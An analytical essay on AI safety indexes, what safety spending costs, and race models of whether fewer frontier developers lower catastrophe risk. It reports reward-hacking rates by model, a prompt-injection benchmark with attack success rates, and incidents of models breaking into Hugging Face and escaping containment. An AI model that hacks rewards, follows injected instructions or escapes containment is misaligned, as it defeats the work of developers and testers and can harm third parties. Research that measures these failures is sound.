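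The grades for risk assessment reflect large differences in what the companies publish about their main models. Anthropic had nine biologists and two chemists try to get help with weapons from Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 attack 15 simulated computer networks, and brought in British and American government testers and private firms. Google DeepMind also used outside testers for weapons and cyberattacks.

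Meta's report on its Muse Spark model is closer to the leaders' work than its overall score suggests. Meta couldn't rule out that the model, without safeguards, would contribute substantially to a chemical or biological attack, so it treated the risk as high and added protections. xAI published less about Grok 4.1. It reported scores on standard question sets and hacking challenges, but didn't assign the model a risk level under its own framework or publish tests of whether the model could automate AI research.

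The Future of Life Institute found no published tests of DeepSeek's V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral Large 3 for biological or cyber risks. Some of this gap may be reasonable, since stronger models need more expensive tests. The panel graded every company against the same absolute standard, so a developer with a harmless model would lose marks for leaving out tests that only the leaders need, though it would have to run at least a few tests to know that its model was harmless.

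Outside testing has weaknesses even at the leading developers. OpenAI finished some of it only after its staff had been using the model widely. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also pay some of their testers, and no company had a fully independent audit of its evaluations.

All three leaders have a published safety framework, as do Meta and xAI, while Alibaba, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral do not. The panel considered xAI's thresholds practically non-binding because the framework doesn't tie crossing one to a decision about release. But a small budget doesn't prevent a company from writing a framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one, including the start-ups Magic and Cohere, though Cohere's 8% shows how little a framework may contain.

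### Budget, capability, country or choice

Budget doesn't explain much of the variation in scores among companies that could easily pay for safety work. Anthropic scores higher than Meta and Google, though it has far less revenue than either. Alibaba is almost tied with Z.ai despite having a much larger budget, and xAI scores below both. Budget may still limit what the smallest companies can do.

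Capability fits the rankings better, at least at the top. Several things could explain that besides pressure on developers who fall behind. The leaders' models are more dangerous and so need more tests, and regulators and journalists watch the leaders more closely. Some founders also cared about safety before their companies had a lead. A ranking at one date can't separate these explanations.

A company's home country only partly explains its grade. The three companies with failing grades are xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from France. Mistral came last although the EU has some of the strictest AI laws. National rules do affect what outsiders can see. Chinese companies must file information about their algorithms and carry out security assessments before release, but China has no binding national rule specifically covering the risks of frontier models. The Future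 of Life Institute suggests that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because they deal with the government in other ways.

Management choice best explains quick changes. Between the two editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The panel noticed that Meta took the risks of advanced AI more seriously after a change of leadership, and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Neither change looks like the effect of a fixed cost, because the burden of such a cost on a large company would seldom change much in half a year.

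Rich companies' models also don't always do well when tested for safety. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes results that Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, published in December 2026. One of the 17 benchmarks measures *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without really doing the task.

| Model | Developer | Rate of reward hacking |
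|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Google's poor result comes from one of its smaller, cheaper models. On another benchmark, which hides malicious instructions in the material a model reads, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon did best. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded less than 3% of the time against these two models and 94.3% of the time against an open-weight model from Nvidia, one of the richest companies in the world. Open-weight models generally did badly, including those from the Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot. This matters more than it would for closed models, because developers of open-weight models can't filter what others do with them.

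Leading developers have had serious failures too. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face about a month after the index stopped collecting evidence. The panel had just ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, largely because of its broad testing. Anthropic also had a containment failure that summer. Such accidents result partly from capability, since a weak model is less able to escape from a test. A developer can therefore do more safety work than its rivals and still create more danger.

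The best evidence that a lagging company can still be careful comes from disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored companies out of 100 on how openly they describe their models and practices. The average was about 41. IBM, a huge company whose models are well behind the frontier, got 95, the highest score in the index's history. Two much smaller developers, Writer and AI21 Labs, also scored far above average. All three sell mainly to businesses, which may demand more documentation than ordinary users do. The scores measure openness rather than safety, but they show that a developer can be open even if it is small or its models are weaker.

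### Pausing only with a lead

Anthropic's safety policy explicitly depends on the company's position relative to competitors. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

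A lagging developer could never meet that condition. If every company adopted the same rule, at most one would have to pause at any time, and in a close race none would. The condition has some justification, since a company that pauses alone may lose the lead to a less careful one. But the condition also removes the commitment in the situation where the race models predict the most pressure to cut corners.

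Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. One member of the index's panel thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board." OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. Conditions like this one depend on rivals' behavior, not on how much safety costs as a share of revenue. They resemble the strongest result in the experiment, where players responded to a rival's Unsafe move with one of their own.

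A company can still do more than its policy requires. Anthropic announced its six-week training delay at the end of November 2026, when it had little or no lead over OpenAI. That month, Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra level with Claude Fable 5.2 on one capability index and only three points behind on another. So Anthropic slowed down without the kind of lead its policy treats as a condition for pausing, although a short delay is a much smaller sacrifice than an open-ended pause.

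### When a low score means silence

Most of these ratings measure how much a company discloses as well as how safe it is. The Future of Life Institute says it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. It assumes that companies' official reports are true. It couldn't assess spending on protecting model weights, which companies rarely publish, so a developer could have excellent security and get no credit for it. On governance, some panel members found almost nothing to assess at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there.

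Some indicators reward disclosure directly, including one that records whether a company answered the institute's 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it. xAI did not return the survey, for the first time, so part of its fall may reflect reduced disclosure to the institute.

Disclosure, like other documentation, has a fixed cost. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* asked 23 companies to take part and allowed two months for them to prepare their own reports. Only seven did, and the researchers wrote six more. If three employees spent those two months on a report, at the earlier invented figure of $1 million a year each, it would cost $500,000. That is 0.1% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million and 0.001% for one with $50 billion.

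A small developer that does careful work may therefore get a worse score than a large one that does the same work, because it has nobody free to write it up. A lack of staff can't be why Alibaba and xAI left the survey unanswered, since Z.ai has far less money than either and still returned it.

Z.ai's report on its GLM-5 model shows that whether a test counts as safety work can depend on how the developer presents it. Z.ai ran a public benchmark that measures whether a model can find security flaws in real software, and reported a score of 43.2%. OpenAI and Anthropic use similar tests to decide how dangerous a model is, but Z.ai presented the result as a measure of what its model could do. Z.ai had already paid for the test, so turning the result into a risk assessment would have meant deciding what score was too high and what the company would do about it.

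## Market concentration and its effect on risk

Safety costs can reduce the number of competing AI developers, as some people would like, only if they are large relative to a developer's other costs, and for frontier developers they appear to be small.

### Safety spending beside computing

Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025 were $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for computing power. The earlier rough estimate put its computing for safety research at $220 million, and its planned share of embedded evaluation is at least $200 million a year. Together these come to 3.3% of operating expenses and about 6% of the computing bill. This total leaves out salaries, security and filters, and it includes planned future spending, while the expenses are from a year when the company was much smaller. But even if the true total were three times as high, it would be 10% of operating expenses and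 about a sixth of the computing bill.

Compliance costs look even smaller. If a large developer's duties under the FRONTIER Act cost $10 million a year, an invented figure, that would be 0.08% of Anthropic's operating expenses. Delay probably costs far more, but it gives large developers no advantage over small ones.

### The dispute over natural monopoly

Training costs are more likely than safety costs to keep rivals out. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI may be a *natural monopoly*, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. Training a model costs far more than answering one more question, so a company's average cost per answer falls as it gains users. Those users also supply data that improves the model, which attracts more users. Narechania and Sitaraman want governments to consider regulating prices and products, or paying for public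 alternatives, before one company becomes too strong to challenge. If they are right, fixed safety costs add to an existing trend toward concentration.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that a fixed cost shuts out rivals only if it is large compared with the market. They estimate that training GPT-5 cost perhaps $1 billion and that running ChatGPT for all its users costs around $5 billion, compared with expected revenue of more than $13 billion for OpenAI in 2025. By that test, a $100 million safety programme would be a very minor barrier, since it would take less than 1% of OpenAI's revenue alone.

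Goldstein and Salib also argue that companies can follow the leading developers cheaply. GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train. In late 2024 DeepSeek reported training a much better model, V3, for just over $5 million. Critics objected that this figure leaves out the research behind the model, and Goldstein and Salib answer that others can now repeat the training without repeating the research. They cite an estimate that the cost of training halves every eight months. Each further improvement at the frontier takes a disproportionate increase in computing power, so a company can get fairly close to the frontier for much less money. They think user data matters less now that developers improve models mainly by having them practise on problems with checkable answers.

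Goldstein and Salib don't discuss what this means for safety costs, but their figures imply that a fixed safety cost becomes less important for leaders over time and more important for the low-cost followers they expect to keep the market competitive. They also cite an estimate that training costs for the *largest* models double every eight months. Suppose that a model costs $100 million to train and $10 million to make safe. Two years later, the leader's newest model costs $800 million to train, so a $10 million safety cost would add 1.25%. A follower could match the original model for $12.5 million, and the same safety cost would add 80%.

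In practice, the gap between the leader and its followers should be narrower, because the leader's safety costs rise with capability and a follower can copy some of the work. Laws also exempt many models that are cheap to train. DeepSeek's training run for V3 was well below the American laws' threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and even below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Followers would be at risk if a future law set a low threshold, or if customers demanded the same checks from every developer.

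The best objection to Goldstein and Salib is that a company with better internal models can use them to develop the next generation faster, and so pull further ahead. Choi and colleagues attribute this argument to the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra. Goldstein and Salib's evidence comes mostly from a period when people did nearly all the research. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led about a quarter of its AI research work in August 2026 somewhat supports the objection, although Chinese open-weight models have so far stayed close behind.

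Comparing safety costs with computing costs can also mislead because, when profits are thin, even a small cost can make a company unprofitable and push it out of the market. Goldstein and Salib sketch a future in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year, but competition holds their profit margins to about 1%, roughly what American grocery stores earn. A company in that market would lose money if it spent two percentage points more of its revenue on safety than its rivals did. Today's frontier companies already lose money because they invest so much, so their survival depends on investors, who have been generous. Goldstein and Salib cite February 2026 funding rounds of $110 billion for OpenAI and $30 billion for Anthropic.

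Safety costs are therefore currently unlikely to determine who competes at the frontier. They could determine whether a developer with a cheap model and little revenue enters the market, if a law covers that developer. They could also deter a small specialist in a dangerous field, such as protein design.

### Speed, safety and the number of firms

If a safety cost drives out a developer, the AI industry becomes more concentrated. Economists have had to rely on theory to judge whether that would make the industry safer. European privacy law briefly concentrated the market for website suppliers, but this doesn't show how concentration would affect AI safety.

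*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down. If the industry's total resources are fixed, spreading them over more firms shifts more of them into speed, so AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives.

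A much simpler version of this trade-off, invented here to show the arithmetic, has N equal firms. Each puts a share *s* of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. A firm's chance of winning is its share of all the speed in the race, and if it wins, its AGI causes a disaster with probability *s*. The winner gains 100 if there is no disaster. A disaster costs every firm 100, including the losers. No firm then wants to change its choice when

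s = (N − 1) / (3N − 1)

| Number of firms | Share put into speed (also the chance of disaster) | Expected result for each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | +20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 27% | −9 |
| 10 | 31% | −24 |

A firm's safety work matters only if the firm wins. Each firm is less likely to win a crowded race, so it has less reason to do that work. The added risk shrinks quickly as more firms enter, from five percentage points for the third firm to about a quarter of a point for the tenth.

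The example also has what Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call a critical market size, here three firms. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below this size, but when it is above, they expect to lose and race anyway. A fourth firm expects to lose 9 if it joins the race and 25 if it stays out while the other three race. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe hurts firms whether or not they took part, so they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

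Greater danger may not stop them either. Tan's race model has a similar result. Tan cites Growiec and Prettner (2025), who found that a higher risk of extinction also makes people more impatient, so they invest less in reducing that risk.

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical size. Extra resources can make AGI safer when there are few firms, because the firms spend more on safety as well as on speed, but they make it more dangerous when there are many. Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

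Compliance paperwork that makes no model safer effectively cuts each firm's resources. In an industry below the critical size, this would make a catastrophe more likely even if every firm stayed in business. In an industry above that size, it would make one less likely, because firms would have less money to spend on racing. A requirement to do useful safety work is different because it puts the money directly into safety.

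Nobody knows whether today's frontier has more or fewer firms than the critical size. In the simple example, the critical size is 2 + 100/D, where D is each firm's loss from a disaster. Lowering D from 100 to 25 raises the critical size from three firms to six, so the answer depends on how bad the companies think a disaster would be for them.

Bueno de Mesquita also suggests that a company may support regulation because common rules let it spend more on safety without losing ground to rivals. This motive doesn't require public spirit, and it fits Anthropic's remark about SB 53 at least as well as a wish to raise rivals' costs does.

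### The prize for arriving first

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much faster competing companies develop AI than they would under a shared limit. The model covers a *takeoff period*, which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

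A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab. Slowing down can reduce that danger because safety researchers have more time to learn before each new level of capability arrives. It also prolongs exposure to the dangerous models that already exist, so delay would only add to the risk if safety research produced no new knowledge.

Labs hurry because an early arrival improves their odds of winning a commercial prize. With Gan's settings, a lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of the prize, up from a third if all three are level. A lab will accept another month of delay only if the month reduces the industry's total hazard (the monthly risks added up) by at least

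Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%, which measures impatience for future profit. κ, set at 0.075, measures how sensitive the prize is to arrival dates. π is the prize's share of the labs' total potential gain, which is half when there are three labs. For three labs the formula gives 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. A rule that slowed all three equally would be worth accepting for a reduction in the hazard of only 0.25%, because no lab's odds of winning the prize would change and the labs together would count the whole hazard, whereas each lab alone counts only a third of it.

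| Labs | Hazard reduction needed for a month's delay | Computing spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four, racing | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three labs would spend half their computing on capability research. The 69 months follow from those inputs. If racing carried a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, a common rule would lower it to 3.8%, and the gap between racing and coordination would shrink from 69 percentage points to 21.

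The doubling of the required hazard reduction from two labs to four also depends heavily on Gan's assumption that the industry's hazard stays constant and is divided among the labs, so that each lab counts a smaller part of it. The incentive to hurry hardly changes. By Gan's formula, arriving a month earlier is worth 2.5% of a lab's value with two labs, 2.75% with three and 2.7% with four.

Gan also tries a version in which each lab brings its own fixed hazard. The reduction needed for a month's delay is then 7.5% with two labs, 8.3% with three and 8.0% with four, so a fourth lab would make the others slightly more willing to delay. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five labs, because each extra lab adds its own hazard. Both versions favour fewer labs, but the claim that extra labs add danger is stronger than the claim that they make each lab race harder.

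In the model, the race can also be slowed without removing any lab. If every lab published all its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so moving faster would not help any lab win the prize. Each lab's research would also move the whole industry forward, so each would take into account all the hazard it added. The labs would then slow to the same pace as under a common rule. Open-weight releases fall well short of this, because developers publish late and keep some research private, and foreign competitors can read whatever they publish. Sharing safety methods lowers a follower's costs but would not remove the prize for speed.

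Restraint by a single lab achieves much less. If one of the three labs slowed to the pace of the common rule, its rivals would cut capability research only from 50% to 35% of their computing, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%. UChicago Harris gives a more hopeful account of the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which competitors also slow down if one company can convincingly commit to caution.

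A common rule also needs someone to notice cheating. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) argues that cheating is easier to notice with few labs, though each agreement still takes effort to set up and verify. Three labs form three pairs that have to trust each other, while ten form 45.

None of this shows that fixed safety costs make the race safer. In Gan's model, the labs are identical, none can enter or leave, and each spends the same 5% of its computing on safety, so there is no fixed safety cost. Going from three labs to two also removes an equal competitor, whereas a fixed cost is most likely to drive out a small developer that is well behind. In Gan's contest, a lab two years behind two level leaders would have only about an 8% chance of the prize, so its departure would hardly change how fast the leaders go.

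### What a smaller field would lose

With one firm, the formula in the simple example gives *s* = 0. A monopolist has no rivals to race against, so it puts everything into safety and never causes a disaster. Monopoly looks perfect in this example because the only risk included is accidents in a race.

A monopolist could be extremely careful about accidents and still be dangerous because of what it might do with its position. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes the fear that one company could gain a decisive advantage in AI and turn its economic dominance into political control. Having three companies instead of one doesn't rule this out, but it gives customers and governments alternatives.

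Concentration can also make a single fault more damaging. Choi and colleagues warn that if banks and hospitals all rely on a few AI systems, one flaw could disrupt them simultaneously. Having more companies would reduce this risk only if their systems were substantially different. Most leading language models descend from a small set of original models, so they may share the same faults even when different companies sell them.

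The same caution applies to research. Suppose three companies each try a different approach to alignment, each with an independent 30% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 66%, compared with 51% for two companies. A follower that copies the leader's methods doesn't improve these odds, but it does add another competitor to the race. Losing a copier would therefore do less harm than losing a company with its own ideas. Yet both face the same fixed cost, and if anything it is harder on the company with its own ideas, because that company has less to copy.

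Concentration would probably weaken outside scrutiny too. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, which requires at least two companies with the skill to do it. Regulators can judge one company's claims by comparing them with another's. Amodei's "race to the top" also depends on staff who can choose an employer for its safety practices, and their threat to leave is weak if there is no comparable company to join.

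Competition gives companies some reason to be safe, since customers avoid products that leak their data or make costly mistakes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* accepts that fierce competition should lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident, partly because safety and product quality are hard to separate. But it argues that they neglect rare catastrophes. If so, a more concentrated market might prevent more catastrophes but fewer everyday failures.

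*The Polarity Problem* argues that a world with several powerful AI systems tends to be safer than a world with one. The argument is about the number of independent, power-seeking systems, not the number of developers. One company could run thousands of such systems, and several companies could all depend on the same one.

Reducing the number of AI developers in one country may not reduce the number worldwide. If an American rule causes one of three firms to close and another opens where the rule doesn't apply, there are still three firms, and the new one may do less safety work. How often this would happen depends partly on whom the rule covers. A duty on anyone who sells to American customers would still apply to firms based abroad, much as the GDPR applies to companies outside Europe, but a duty on anyone who trains a model in America would not apply to firms that train elsewhere. Neither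 duty would do much about people who download an open-weight model from abroad.

### Staying and skipping the work

The argument for letting fixed costs reduce the number of developers also depends on developers leaving the market when they can't afford the safety work. They may instead stay and evade the rule, especially if enforcement is weak.

In the simple example, three equal firms each put 25% of their resources into speed, and the chance of disaster is 25%. If a safety cost drives one firm out, the chance falls to 20%. If that firm instead stays but cuts its safety work by a third, half its resources go into speed. The other two respond by raising their own share from 25% to 30%, and the chance of disaster rises to 39%. Because cutting corners adds 14 percentage points of risk and leaving removes only 5, the cost reduces the expected risk only if the firm is almost three times as likely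 to leave as to cut corners.

Exit and evasion both change the risk less when the firm is small. If the third firm has a tenth of the others' resources, the chance of disaster is 22% when it races normally, 20% when it leaves and 25% when it puts half its resources into speed. These numbers assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, but a developer that loses the race can still release a model that helps someone attack a power grid. A small firm's exit would therefore prevent more harm than the example suggests, and its evasion would cause more.

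Better enforcement would make exit more likely than evasion, but fixed costs would still push out the companies with the least money. xAI and Alibaba have low safety scores but could pay any of the bills estimated here, while Writer and AI21 Labs, which are unusually transparent, would find the same bills much harder to pay. A government that wants fewer companies competing for the sake of safety could instead stop those whose models fail a safety test, whatever their size.
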